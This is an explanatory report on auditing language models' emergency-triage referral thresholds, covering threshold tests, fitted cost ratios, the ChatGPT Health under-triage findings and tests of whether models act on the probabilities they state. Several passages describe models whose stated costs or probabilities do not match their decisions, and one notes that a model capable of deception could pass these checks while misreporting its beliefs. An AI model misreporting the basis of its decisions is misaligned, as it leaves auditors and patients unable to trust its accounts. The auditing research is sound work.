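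Small samples add uncertainty to both rates, so both differences have to be statistically significant. The test also gives only the direction of the difference between thresholds, not its size. An inconclusive result doesn't mean that the thresholds are equal, as *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) emphasises. That study of peer review applies the robust test to papers with scores close to the acceptance cut-off, where most decisions are nearly marginal.

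### Risk-adjusted regression

If the records contain detailed information about each person, an analyst can estimate risk directly instead of assuming a curve. In the method Jung and colleagues call risk-adjusted regression, the analyst first uses the recorded details and outcomes to estimate each person's risk. The analyst then runs a regression that compares the groups' decisions while controlling only for this estimate. If women are less likely than men to be referred at the same estimated risk, they face a stricter standard. Leaving out other controls prevents an unjustified rule, such as the diploma requirement in the *Griggs* case, from hiding the disparity.

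The third step is a sensitivity analysis, which checks how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to affect decisions and outcomes to change the conclusion. This matters because police records show outcomes only for people whom officers searched. If officers had good reasons to search that they did not write down, the people they searched were riskier than others with the same recorded details. A model based on those searches will then overestimate the risk of everyone else.

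Gaebler and Goel's risk estimates for New York show how much data the method needs. They trained a model on about 800,000 stops that included a frisk, using 33 recorded details such as the time, the place and the officer's reason for the stop, and then applied it to 1.1 million later stops. Its estimates were reasonably accurate for risks below 9%, which covers about 99% of people, but somewhat too high for White people. This kind of error can create a false disparity, because people in different groups with the same estimated risk then have different true risks. Gaebler and Goel still suggest that risk-adjusted regression may be better when analysts can estimate risk accurately, and recommend their own test mainly for sparse data.

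### Hospitals, prompts and case types in place of departments

*Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) applies the threshold test to a medical decision. An audit of a language model's referrals could also use the test, but would need a substitute for police departments.

Hospitals are the closest equivalent. If the same model runs with the same prompt everywhere, the investigator might assume one threshold per group across all hospitals. Two groups could then be compared using three hospitals, which provide 12 rates for 10 unknowns. The assumption would fail if the model became more cautious whenever the text mentioned a remote clinic. The additive terms would also be doubtful, because patients who need an interpreter may be mostly elderly in one hospital and mostly young workers in another, so their risk relative to other patients would differ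 between the two.

Varying the prompt is a neater design, because the investigator can give the model the same patients each time. One prompt might tell it to refer whenever in doubt, and another to refer only clear emergencies. The patients' true risks stay the same, so each group has one risk distribution and a different threshold for each prompt. Three prompts provide six rates per group for five unknowns, without any additive terms linking the groups. The investigator has to account for reusing the same patients when calculating the uncertainty.

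This works only if the prompt changes the threshold without changing the risk estimates. Young and Matthews's triage audit gives reason to doubt that, since an instruction to ignore demographics made one model's answers flip far more often. A partial check is to test for monotonicity, which holds if every patient the model refers under the strict prompt is also referred under the lenient one.

Case types, such as chest pain, headache and abdominal pain, are the least suitable replacement. The additive terms would require the ratio of women's odds of an emergency to men's to be the same for every complaint. But chest pain is more dangerous in middle-aged men, while abdominal pain can be an emergency because of an ectopic pregnancy only in women. The threshold may also differ between complaints for good reasons, since missing a stroke does more harm than missing a sprain.

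Whichever of these replacements is used, the model may not have a sharp threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested whether small open language models followed a stated rule for when to answer or abstain. The prompt gave the probability that their answer was correct. As that probability rose, the models became only gradually more likely to answer, and some hardly changed. These were not triage decisions or leading models, but the result is a reason to check for a sharp threshold before assuming one.

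Decisions that change gradually with risk, rather than switching at a fixed threshold, can distort the threshold test. When Pierson and colleagues added random variation to the thresholds in artificial data, the estimated thresholds fell steadily as the variation increased. The gap between groups persisted because the variation was the same for every group. If a language model is more erratic with one group, that group's estimated threshold could be too low. With a language model, unlike a police officer, an investigator can measure part of this variation by running each case several times.

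An audit based on past hospital visits also has outcomes for the patients whom the language model would have sent home, because the hospital assessed them whatever the model would have advised. In the table of 1,000 patients, these outcomes show whether the model missed 16, 36 or 66 emergencies, and therefore which threshold is correct if the risks follow a discriminant distribution. The investigator can calculate the threshold separately for each group, without additive terms and with data from only one hospital. The investigator must still assume the shape of the distribution, unless they obtain the risk estimates from the model itself.

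## Can a language model's threshold be recovered from its own probabilities?

An investigator can ask a language model for its risk estimate, which isn't possible when studying old police records. The investigator gives the model each case twice, in separate conversations. In one, the model states the probability that the patient needs emergency care, called its elicited probability. In the other, it decides whether to refer the patient. Keeping the conversations separate prevents the model from adjusting one answer to match the other.

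One patient in the triage study by Yamin and colleagues is a 58-year-old former smoker who passed red urine once this morning, without pain, and now feels fine. One prompt asks the model for the probability that he needs emergency care now, without mentioning costs or decisions. A second prompt asks whether he should go to the emergency department, yes or no. If the model puts his risk at 15% and refers him, its threshold is no higher than 15%. If it puts another patient's risk at 8% and doesn't refer her, its threshold is above 8%. With hundreds of cases, the investigator can locate the threshold without knowing what happened to any patient or assuming a shape for the risk distribution. The method assumes that the model acts on the probabilities it states.

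### Estimating the cost ratio

A language model's answers rarely divide cleanly at a threshold. It may refer one patient at a probability of 12% but not another at 14%. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* by using a discrete-choice model, which economists use to infer people's preferences from their choices.

Let c_FN be the cost of a missed emergency and c_FP the cost of an unnecessary referral. The discrete-choice model adds a random amount to the expected cost of each option, to represent everything the analyst can't explain, and assumes that the decision maker takes the option with the lower total. With the usual assumption about how the random amounts vary, the chance of a referral for a patient with elicited probability p is

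Pr(refer | p) = 1 / (1 + exp((c_FN + c_FP)(t − p)/β)), where t = c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN).

Here β is the scale of the random amounts, and t is the decision threshold. This is the gradual rule that Gaebler and Goel considered, with k = (c_FN + c_FP)/β. The analyst looks for the costs that make the model's actual decisions most probable.

The analyst can recover only the ratio of the two costs from the decisions. Doubling both costs and β leaves every probability in the formula unchanged, so the analyst sets β to 1 and ignores the absolute size of the costs. If the fitted costs are 8 for a miss and 2 for an unnecessary referral, the threshold is 20%, and the model refers 73% of patients whose risk is 30%. If the fitted costs are 40 and 10, the threshold is still 20%, but the model refers 99% of those patients. The larger fitted costs mean only that the model's decisions are less random.

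At a threshold t, the cost ratio is (1 − t)/t, so extreme ratios are hard to estimate precisely. A threshold of 2% gives a ratio of 49:1 and a threshold of 1% gives 99:1, so a difference of one percentage point roughly doubles the ratio.

### Stated and revealed cost ratios

In their May 2026 study, Yamin and colleagues applied the method to four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and colic in crying infants. They tested GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout, all from 2025.

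The models could also defer the diagnosis, which adds a third loss and a second threshold. For example, suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed diagnosis and 0.4 for a deferral. Ruling the disease out has the lowest expected loss when the disease's probability is below 10%, because the expected loss from a miss is then below 0.4. Diagnosing it has the lowest expected loss above 60%, and deferring does in between. Pauker and Kassirer's physician also has two thresholds, because the physician can order a test before deciding whether to treat.

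Yamin and colleagues check whether a set of costs describes a model's behaviour by calculating a consistency score. This is the percentage of cases in which the model chose the decision with the lowest expected cost, given its elicited probability and those costs. The table compares the costs fitted to each model's decisions with the costs the model recommended when asked. For the last column, the decision prompt included the model's own elicited probability.

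| Model | Recommended costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs match the decisions better than the recommended costs do for every model, though only slightly for Llama 4 Scout. The models generally recommended a higher cost for a missed diagnosis, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. Asking about a particular patient instead of the task in general didn't consistently improve the match.

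Yamin and colleagues conclude that models often can't describe the costs behind their own decisions. But the prompt asked what the relative costs "should be" in a decision-support system, not which costs the model itself applied. The mismatch between a model's stated costs and its decisions may therefore partly reflect a difference between what it recommends and what it does. Either way, a model's stated cost ratio gives an auditor poor evidence of its threshold.

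A model can also get a high consistency score by giving nearly the same answer every time. Several of the models deferred almost all their diagnoses on some tasks, and a very low deferral cost explains that behaviour whatever the probabilities are. On the diabetes task, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 98.6% with its fitted costs and 0% with its recommended ones, as would be expected if it nearly always deferred but recommended costs under which it never should. Decisions that are nearly all the same give little evidence of how a model weighs a miss against a false alarm. The comparison also favours the fitted costs, because the analysts fitted them to the same decisions they used for scoring.

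Including the probability in the prompt made the decisions much more consistent, but the models also deferred less often, as if the penalty for deferring had increased. An investigator who adds the probability to make sure the model uses it therefore measures a different threshold from the one patients would face.

Random error in the elicited probabilities had little effect. When Yamin and colleagues asked for each probability five times and used the average, the typical cost ratio changed by less than 2%. This check can't detect an error that always goes in the same direction, as when a model states lower risks for women than the ones it acts on.

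Finally, Yamin and colleagues told the models what relative weight to give each type of error. The ratios revealed by the models' decisions usually moved towards the requested ones, but many fell short or overshot. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and most often for DeepSeek R1.

They also predicted how much each instruction would reduce the total cost of a model's errors if the model fully adopted the requested costs. The correlation between these predictions and the actual reductions was 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the predictions instead used the costs fitted to the model's decisions after the instruction. This suggests that the instructions fell short mainly because the models adopted the requested costs imperfectly. However, some of the increase in correlation is automatic, because the second set of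 predictions uses the same decisions whose results it predicts.

### The ChatGPT Health test

The July 2026 triage study reanalyses a test that Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and the researchers tested it within days. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. Each of the 60 descriptions had 16 variants, for a total of 960 cases. The variants covered every combination of two races, two sexes, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether there was an obstacle to getting care.

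ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had independently set the correct level, and for half of the descriptions they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

Of the 64 responses to clear emergencies, which covered only two conditions, 33 advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the product under-triaged 28 of the 32 variants of an asthma attack and 5 of the 32 variants of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It sent all 128 variants of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta to the emergency department. The 52% failure rate therefore mostly reflects one asthma scenario and isn't a good estimate for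 emergencies in general.

In the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health's explanations mentioned the patient's raised carbon dioxide, an early sign that breathing is failing, but described his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. One explanation called the attack "not clearly life-threatening right now". That phrase could reflect either a low estimate of the risk or a referral threshold close to certainty.

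Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex. Among the 224 responses to clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours, the product under-triaged 19 of 112 Black patients and 16 of 112 White patients. The figures for women and men were also 19 and 16. Because there were so few errors, the data are compatible with a difference between Black and White patients of about −8 to +14 percentage points.

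The three-patient difference between racial groups comes entirely from the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results, where the product under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight White patients. Across all the other cases, it under-triaged 15 patients in each group. If the responses were independent, a split at least as uneven as four to one would arise by chance about 28% of the time. The prompts stated race only for Black patients, so the comparison is between patients labelled Black and patients with no racial label.

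In the published reply to the journal's reviewers, Ramaswamy acknowledges that the interval is wide because errors were rare, and that it doesn't demonstrate equity. One reviewer objected that 960 responses overstate the size of the test, since most of the variations hardly changed the answers. The exception was the statement from a friend or relative, which raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3% in cases where the physicians accepted two levels.

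Each response also included a confidence rating, but this can't replace a risk estimate. If a model is 90% confident that a patient should see a doctor tomorrow, we still can't infer a definite probability of an emergency. The ratings also didn't predict errors among responses to the same description.

OpenAI told Pulse, a British publication for general practitioners, that the study did not reflect typical use of the product and that it continuously updates the model. Newer models still miss some urgent cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. The two studies used different cases, so these results can't establish whether OpenAI has corrected the asthma failure.

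### Eighteen model configurations

Yamin and colleagues used the original 960 variants and another 288 added by Ramaswamy's team, covering the four textbook emergencies and five scenarios about suicidal thoughts. They tested two models from each of three developers: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4 Flash. GPT-5-mini was reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health. Each model ran at three levels of reasoning, for a total of 18 configurations. Each configuration gave a probability for each of the 1,248 variants and decided on each variant eight times, once with no stated costs and once for each of seven cost ratios between 1:100 and 100:1.

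The elicited probabilities ranked patients well. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen emergency receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 18 configurations scored between 0.95 and 1 on the main set of 576 variants, and between 0.86 and 0.94 on the full set.

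The main set is easier because it leaves out the cases on which the physicians hesitated between the emergency department and a doctor's visit. Its 64 emergencies are also the same asthma and ketoacidosis cases as before, so a high score shows that a model rated four descriptions of two conditions above most of 32 other descriptions. The scores on the full set, which has 40 descriptions of emergencies and 38 of other cases, are better evidence of general ability.

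The default decisions, made without stated costs, differed much more. On the main set, ChatGPT Health referred 48% of the emergencies and about 10% of the other patients. The other models that Yamin and colleagues compared with it referred 94% to 100% of the emergencies and 12% to 28% of the other patients.

Which of these results is best depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. If a miss is five times as bad, ChatGPT Health's 33 misses and roughly 51 unnecessary referrals give a weighted total of 33 × 5 + 51 = 216. A model that referred 94% of the emergencies and 12% of the others would have about 4 misses and 61 unnecessary referrals, for a total of 81. A model that referred every emergency and 28% of the others would have 143 unnecessary referrals, for a total of 143. It would have a lower total than the 94% model only if a miss were more than about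 20 times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

Yamin and colleagues then estimated the cost ratio behind each configuration's default decisions, using all 1,248 variants. The ratios implied a moderate to strong priority for catching emergencies. They varied between models and between reasoning levels of the same model, so a hospital that changed the reasoning level to save money could change the threshold without noticing. A single threshold on the elicited probabilities generally reproduced 80% to 100% of a configuration's decisions.

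GPT-5-mini's revealed ratio favours safety, yet the product built on it missed half of the emergencies. The product's instructions may have made it less likely to refer patients. Miscalibration is another possible reason, because the revealed ratio depends on the probabilities that the model outputs. Suppose a model refers patients when the risk it outputs is above 15%, which gives a revealed cost ratio of 5.7:1. If 60% of the patients for whom it outputs 15% are really emergencies, its threshold on true risk is 60%, which corresponds to a ratio of only 0.67:1.

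Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models were poorly calibrated on these cases. However, the researchers who wrote the cases decided how many would be emergencies. The share is 11% in the main set and 51% in the full set, which uses a broader definition. Good calibration on one set therefore would not guarantee good calibration on the other, let alone among real patients.

A hospital can partly correct for miscalibration by having clinicians review a sample of local cases and then choosing the threshold on the model's probabilities that does the least total harm through wrong decisions. This works as long as the model ranks patients well and the relation between predicted and true risk stays the same. A single threshold can't correct an error that affects only one group. If a model underestimates women's risk but not men's, any threshold that suits the men will be too high for the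 women.

### How far did stated costs move the decisions?

Most of the newer models followed instructions on how heavily to weigh a miss against an unnecessary referral. The GPT and DeepSeek models stayed close to the requested ratios across most of the range when they used reasoning, and GPT-5.4 did so even at its lowest reasoning setting. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models without reasoning hardly changed their thresholds, which remained low at every requested ratio. Both Claude models adjusted their thresholds in the right direction at every reasoning level but not far enough, especially when a miss was supposed to count 100 times as much as an unnecessary referral, or a tenth as much. Results were similar when the prompt gave the threshold itself, such as 0.09 instead of a ratio of 10:1.

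These results are better than those for the older models in the May study. The newer models are probably part of the reason, but the task was also simpler, because the models had only two options and no deferral cost to consider.

Yamin and colleagues describe the instructions as ordinary language of the kind a clinical service might use, but the example they print is more technical. It lists a cost of 10 for a missed emergency and 1 for an unnecessary visit, tells the model that it has training in decision analysis, and asks it to minimise the expected cost. A model that can do the arithmetic can work out the threshold from this prompt. No one has tested whether a hospital would get the same result by writing "when in doubt, refer".

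### Did the threshold cause the missed emergencies?

ChatGPT Health's misses could come from a high threshold or from poor discrimination, in the statistical sense of telling emergencies from other cases rather than treating demographic groups differently. To separate these explanations, Yamin and colleagues used GPT-5-mini's elicited probabilities to draw a curve showing the shares of emergencies and of other patients that the model would refer at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves a system along its own curve. If a system lies below GPT-5-mini's curve, no single cost ratio can bring it up to that curve.

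Suppose, as a made-up example, that on its curve GPT-5-mini refers 75% of emergencies when it refers 10% of other patients, and 95% when it refers 20% of them. ChatGPT Health referred 48% of emergencies and 10% of other patients, so it would lie 27 percentage points below the curve. That gap would be due to poor discrimination between emergencies and other cases or to inconsistent decisions. A lower threshold could add the remaining 20 points needed to reach 95%, but it would also lead to more unnecessary referrals.

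Yamin and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health lay below the curve on the main set, and by much less on the full set. They attribute much of the under-triage to the threshold. Their main evidence comes from telling GPT-5-mini that a miss was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. This raised the share of emergencies it referred by roughly 50% on the main set, with no increase in unnecessary referrals, and by roughly 30% on the full set, with a marginal increase. They don't specify whether the 50% and 30% are relative increases or percentage points. Starting from ChatGPT Health's 48%, a rise of 50% would give 72% if relative and 98% if in percentage points.

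This evidence is harder to interpret because unnecessary referrals didn't increase. Lowering a threshold normally leads to referrals for some patients who don't need emergency care, as well as for some who do. An improvement without extra unnecessary referrals suggests that the instruction also made the decisions more consistent with the model's own ranking of the patients, which is a different change from lowering the threshold. But the main set has only four descriptions of emergencies, so a lower threshold could have added only emergencies by chance.

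The analysis also compares two different systems. The version of ChatGPT Health that Ramaswamy's team tested is no longer available, and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions, safeguards or exact configuration. Yamin and colleagues therefore say they are not auditing the product. GPT-5-mini with medium or high reasoning matched the product's published decisions more often than any other model did, which supports using it as a stand-in.

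The answer formats also differed, with ChatGPT Health choosing among four levels and GPT-5-mini answering yes or no. A system that tends to choose the middle of a scale can pick "within 24 to 48 hours" for the asthma patient, but a yes-or-no question has no middle option. This difference could explain some of the apparent change in threshold. Running GPT-5-mini with the original four levels and stated costs would test this.

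### One threshold for all patients

Yamin and colleagues fitted a single threshold to all patients for each configuration and instruction, although the cases vary race and sex systematically. Neither their main results nor the eight figures in their supplement include an analysis by group. The study therefore provides no evidence for or against a double standard in any of the 18 configurations.

High agreement between a model's decisions and a single threshold doesn't rule out different thresholds for men and women. Suppose a model refers men when their risk is above 10% but women only when it is above 20%. A single threshold of 15% mispredicts the decisions only for men with risks between 10% and 15% and women with risks between 15% and 20%. If a tenth of the patients of each sex have risks spread evenly between 10% and 20%, the single threshold reproduces 95% of the decisions, which is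 near the top of the range that Yamin and colleagues report.

Fitting a separate threshold for each group would reveal such a difference, and the released data may be sufficient to do this. Yamin and colleagues say the files contain the elicited probabilities, the decisions, the physicians' labels, details of each case and the full responses. If the details identify the 16 conditions, an analyst could compare 624 variants with women to 624 with men. Each combination of race and sex has the same 312 clinical variants, so differences in how ill the patients are could not explain a gap between women and men.

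The estimate would be less precise than one would expect from these numbers, because all the variants come from 78 descriptions of 39 scenarios. Treating the variants as independent would make the confidence intervals too narrow, so an analyst should resample whole scenarios instead. Cases with elicited probabilities far from the threshold would contribute little to the estimate, so the result could depend on a few borderline scenarios.

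## Does a model act on the probability it states?

A threshold estimated from a model's stated probabilities shows how the model weighs a missed emergency against an unnecessary referral only if those probabilities guide its decisions. A model might output "12%" because medical texts often give such figures, but refer the patient because the description contains the words "chest pain". An analyst could still fit a threshold to its answers, and it might reproduce most of the decisions because patients with chest pain tend to receive higher stated probabilities, but it would not measure that tradeoff.

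*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests of whether a model's stated probability could be guiding its decisions. The tests use only the model's answers and the true outcomes, so they work on commercial models whose internal workings are secret. The investigator doesn't need to know or assume the model's cost ratio.

### Two tests of a stated probability

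The first test checks whether the decision carries information about the outcome that the stated probability lacks. If p is the stated probability, A the decision and Y the true outcome, the requirement is that

A is independent of Y, given p.

Suppose a model states a 10% probability of an emergency for each of 200 patients, then refers 100 of them and sends the other 100 home. If the stated probability contains everything the model used to judge their risk, its choice of whom to refer must depend on something unrelated to their true condition, such as chance. Each group should then include about ten emergencies. If 18 of the referred patients and two of those sent home have emergencies, the decisions reflect information that the stated probability leaves out.

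The stated probability of 10% in this example is perfectly calibrated, because 20 of the 200 patients have an emergency, so a calibration check would miss the problem. If 30 patients in each half had an emergency, the true rate would be 30% and the model would have badly understated the risk. It would still pass the test, because a model can act on the probability it states even when that probability is wrong.

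The second test checks whether a model is more likely to act when it states a higher probability. If it refers 40% of the patients whose risk it puts at 10%, but only 25% of those whose risk it puts at 30%, no cost ratio can explain its decisions.

The condition is more complicated when the model can also defer, because deferrals may rise and then fall as the probability increases. Each action then has a weight, which represents how much more useful it is when the disease is present than when it is absent. The average weight of the model's choices must not fall as the stated probability rises. For example, suppose the weights are 0 for ruling the disease out, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it. A model that rules the disease out in 60% of cases, defers in 30% and diagnoses it in 10% has an average weight of 0.25. Since nobody knows the model's real weights, a computer searches for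 the ones that best satisfy the condition.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a language model that passes both tests is indistinguishable, on the cases tested, from a decision maker who believes the stated probabilities and acts on them with some randomness. The discrete-choice model used to estimate cost ratios describes such a decision maker, so failing either test also casts doubt on those ratios. Passing doesn't prove that the language model believes the probabilities it states, and one capable of sophisticated deception could pass while misreporting them.

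A model can fail without having a better estimate than the one it states. The proof assumes that costs depend only on the decision and the outcome, but a model may reasonably have a lower threshold for suspected strokes than for suspected fractures. If it also understates the risk of strokes, emergencies will be more common among the patients it refers than among those it sends home at the same stated probability, and it will fail the first test.

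### Results on four diagnostic tasks

The researchers applied the tests to the same four diagnostic tasks and four models from 2025 as in their study of cost ratios. They used 200 cases per task and repeated each prompt five times. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, and recalibrating the stated probabilities did not change this.

To measure the size of the failures, the researchers trained one algorithm to predict the outcome from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from both the probability and the decision. The second column of the table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared prediction error. For the second test, they divided the cases into five groups by stated probability and calculated the smallest rise in average weight from one group to the next. It can range from −1 to 1, and a negative value is a violation.

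| Model | Reduction in prediction error | Smallest rise | Tasks with a statistically clear rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.05 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.06 | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.11 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.07 | 2 of 4 |

Llama 4 Scout's stated probabilities left out the most information. Llama 4 Scout was also the only model to violate the second test, though only slightly (−0.01, on the fever task). Yamin and colleagues consider the discrepancies small for the strongest models, but this describes the averages, and the discrepancies vary widely between tasks. On heart disease, DeepSeek R1's decisions reduced the prediction error by 22%, and those of GPT-5 with high reasoning by 10%. On diabetes, both models' decisions added almost nothing, but if the models deferred nearly every diagnosis, this is weak evidence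 that their probabilities were complete.

Noise may explain part of the failures. When the researchers repeated the same probability prompt, the answers typically varied by 9 to 11 percentage points. If a model acts on something close to its average answer, a single answer measures that average imprecisely, and the decision will seem to contain information beyond the stated probability. Wording also affected Llama 4 Scout's answers, which moved by about 22 points when the prompt added that squared error would determine the score. That addition should not affect an honest estimate.

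### One belief inferred from sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, deal with such noise by treating every answer, including the stated probability, as an imperfect measure of a single underlying number, which they call a latent belief. If a model behaves as though it has a latent belief, an observer should be able to infer it from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the others.

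The researchers tested nine models, including the small Gemma 3 4B and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

Each case came with 16 separate prompts. For a kidney patient, three prompts asked how likely the disease was, as a number, as a range and on a verbal scale. Another asked whether to screen the patient. The other 12 posed the decision with a stated threshold, a stated cost ratio or a bet, using four levels of each. For example, a 10% threshold is equivalent to a cost ratio of 9:1 and to a bet that gains nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

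For each decision prompt, the statistical model is

logit Pr(act | z) = α + β × logit(z),

where z is the latent belief. The model has a 50% chance of acting when z equals logit⁻¹(−α/β), which is its decision threshold for that prompt. The slope β measures how sharply its decisions change around the threshold. With a 10% threshold and a latent belief of 20%, the chance of acting is 84% if β is 2 but only 60% if β is 0.5.

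Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured accuracy with the concordance index, which extends the AUROC to answers with more than two values and is also 0.5 for guessing. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second latent number did not improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone provided more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. An auditor of a strong model may therefore lose little by asking only for the stated probability.

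The framing of the decision affected the weaker models' thresholds. They often required a higher latent belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision under a stated threshold or cost ratio. Their answers still rose with the latent belief, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't consistently convert them into probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra showed little framing effect, and its fitted thresholds were close to the requested ones. A threshold recovered from a weak model with one prompt therefore may not apply to an equivalent prompt.

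Smolin and Wilder also repeated a version of Yamin and colleagues' first test. In highly capable models, the decisions contained little information about the outcome beyond what was in the latent belief, and average violations were below 5% on their relative measure. This version is easier to pass than the original because Smolin and Wilder inferred the latent belief from all 16 answers, including the decisions.

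The latent belief can also change while a model reasons. In a separate experiment, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five passages of reasoning about the same case and gave five probabilities after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the passages. A probability and a decision from separate conversations may therefore follow different reasoning. If a model gives a patient a probability of 8% in one conversation and refers the patient in another, its estimate in the second may have been 15%.

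### Models that hardly follow a stated threshold

The small open models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* behaved very differently. The main experiments tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each version had to abstain from a short factual question if its chance of being correct was below a stated threshold.

When the prompt supplied the chance that the model's earlier answer was correct, it also showed the model that answer and asked whether to give it or abstain. If the chance is 70%, the model should answer at a 50% threshold but abstain at 90%. If the chance is 95%, it should answer at both. The responsiveness score compares how much the model's behaviour changed between thresholds when the rule required a change with how much it changed when the rule did not. Following the rule perfectly gives a score of 1, and ignoring the threshold gives 0. The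 models averaged 0.037, whereas a model whose behaviour changed gradually around the correct thresholds could have scored 0.22.

The models may still be able to compare two numbers despite this result. The average score rose to 0.18 when the prompt described an unspecified quiz question and left out the answer. Two of the four model families also gave their own judgment of the answer about as much weight as the supplied probability, so they may have been acting on an estimate that differed from it.

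The reply format affected the abstention rate much more than the threshold did. At a 75% threshold, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A hospital that introduced a stated cost ratio and a new list of permitted replies at the same time could wrongly attribute the extra referrals to the cost ratio.

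Some larger open models did better when the prompt supplied the probability, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points, respectively. A model that follows a rule when given a probability therefore may not follow it when using its own estimate.

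### Sensitivity and the criterion for acting

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use simple questions about tools to separate a model's ability to recognise when action is needed from its readiness to act. A humidifier helps in a very dry room and makes a dangerously wet one worse. Each question has an evidence score E from −3 to +3, which is positive if using the tool would improve the situation. The researchers fit the curve

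Pr(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(E − τ))).

The slope a is the model's sensitivity, or how strongly its answers respond to the evidence. The criterion τ is the evidence score at which the fitted chance of a yes is 50%. It corresponds to a decision threshold, but is measured on the evidence scale instead of as a probability.

Across 44 open models, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family. In the Qwen3 family, it rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. Size did not determine the criterion. Two 24-billion-parameter releases of Mistral Small had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, so the first tended not to act and the second acted too readily. A hospital that installs a new release of the same model could get a different threshold even if the model's knowledge has not changed.

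Dong and colleagues also moved the criterion deliberately. They altered the internal activity of four models to make them more likely to act, then trained the original models to give the same answers as the altered versions. The criterion shifted towards acting in all four, without a significant change in sensitivity. The shift carried over to six non-medical tests.

Part of the criterion can be a bias towards a particular word. When the researchers reversed the question and asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, they found that the reluctance of three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B came mainly from a bias towards answering "no". In a triage audit based on yes-or-no questions, such a bias could look like a high referral threshold. Asking both whether the patient should go to hospital and whether it would be safe to stay at home would help to separate the two.

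### Why do the results differ?

Differences in model strength explain part of the disagreement. Smolin and Wilder gave the same prompts to weak and strong models, and the weak models' decisions were noisier and more affected by framing. The models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* had at most 32 billion parameters, so their poor results don't contradict the good results for GPT-5.6 Terra. Dong and colleagues' findings also fit this pattern, but they concern the criterion that models apply when the prompt doesn't state one. A stronger model may follow a stated threshold more accurately and still use an unsuitable one by default.

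Deciding whether to abstain also differs from estimating a patient's risk, because the model is judging its own answer rather than something external. Two results suggest that this difference matters. Responsiveness increased greatly when the prompt omitted the question and answer, and Qwen3-14B followed the threshold much better in one task than in the other.

Reasoning before the answer is another likely cause. Smolin and Wilder asked models to reason first, while models in the experiment with supplied probabilities had to answer with a single letter. In the triage study of 18 configurations, the DeepSeek models followed stated cost ratios closely with reasoning and hardly at all without it. That comparison is better evidence about reasoning than a comparison between studies because it holds the model and the cases constant.

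None of these experiments varied model strength, task and reasoning together, so their separate effects remain uncertain. For a triage audit, the most relevant evidence comes from strong models that reason about patients, and it mostly suggests that they act on the probabilities they state. A small model running on a hospital's own computers, or one whose reasoning is turned off to save money, needs its own test.

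### When the stated probabilities hide a group difference

A gap between the probability a model states and the one it acts on is especially troublesome when it differs between groups. Suppose a model uses a 10% referral threshold for everyone and states the same probability for men and women with identical symptoms, but its decisions about women follow an estimate two thirds as high. When it states 12% for both a man and a woman, it acts on 12% for the man and 8% for the woman, so it refers only the man.

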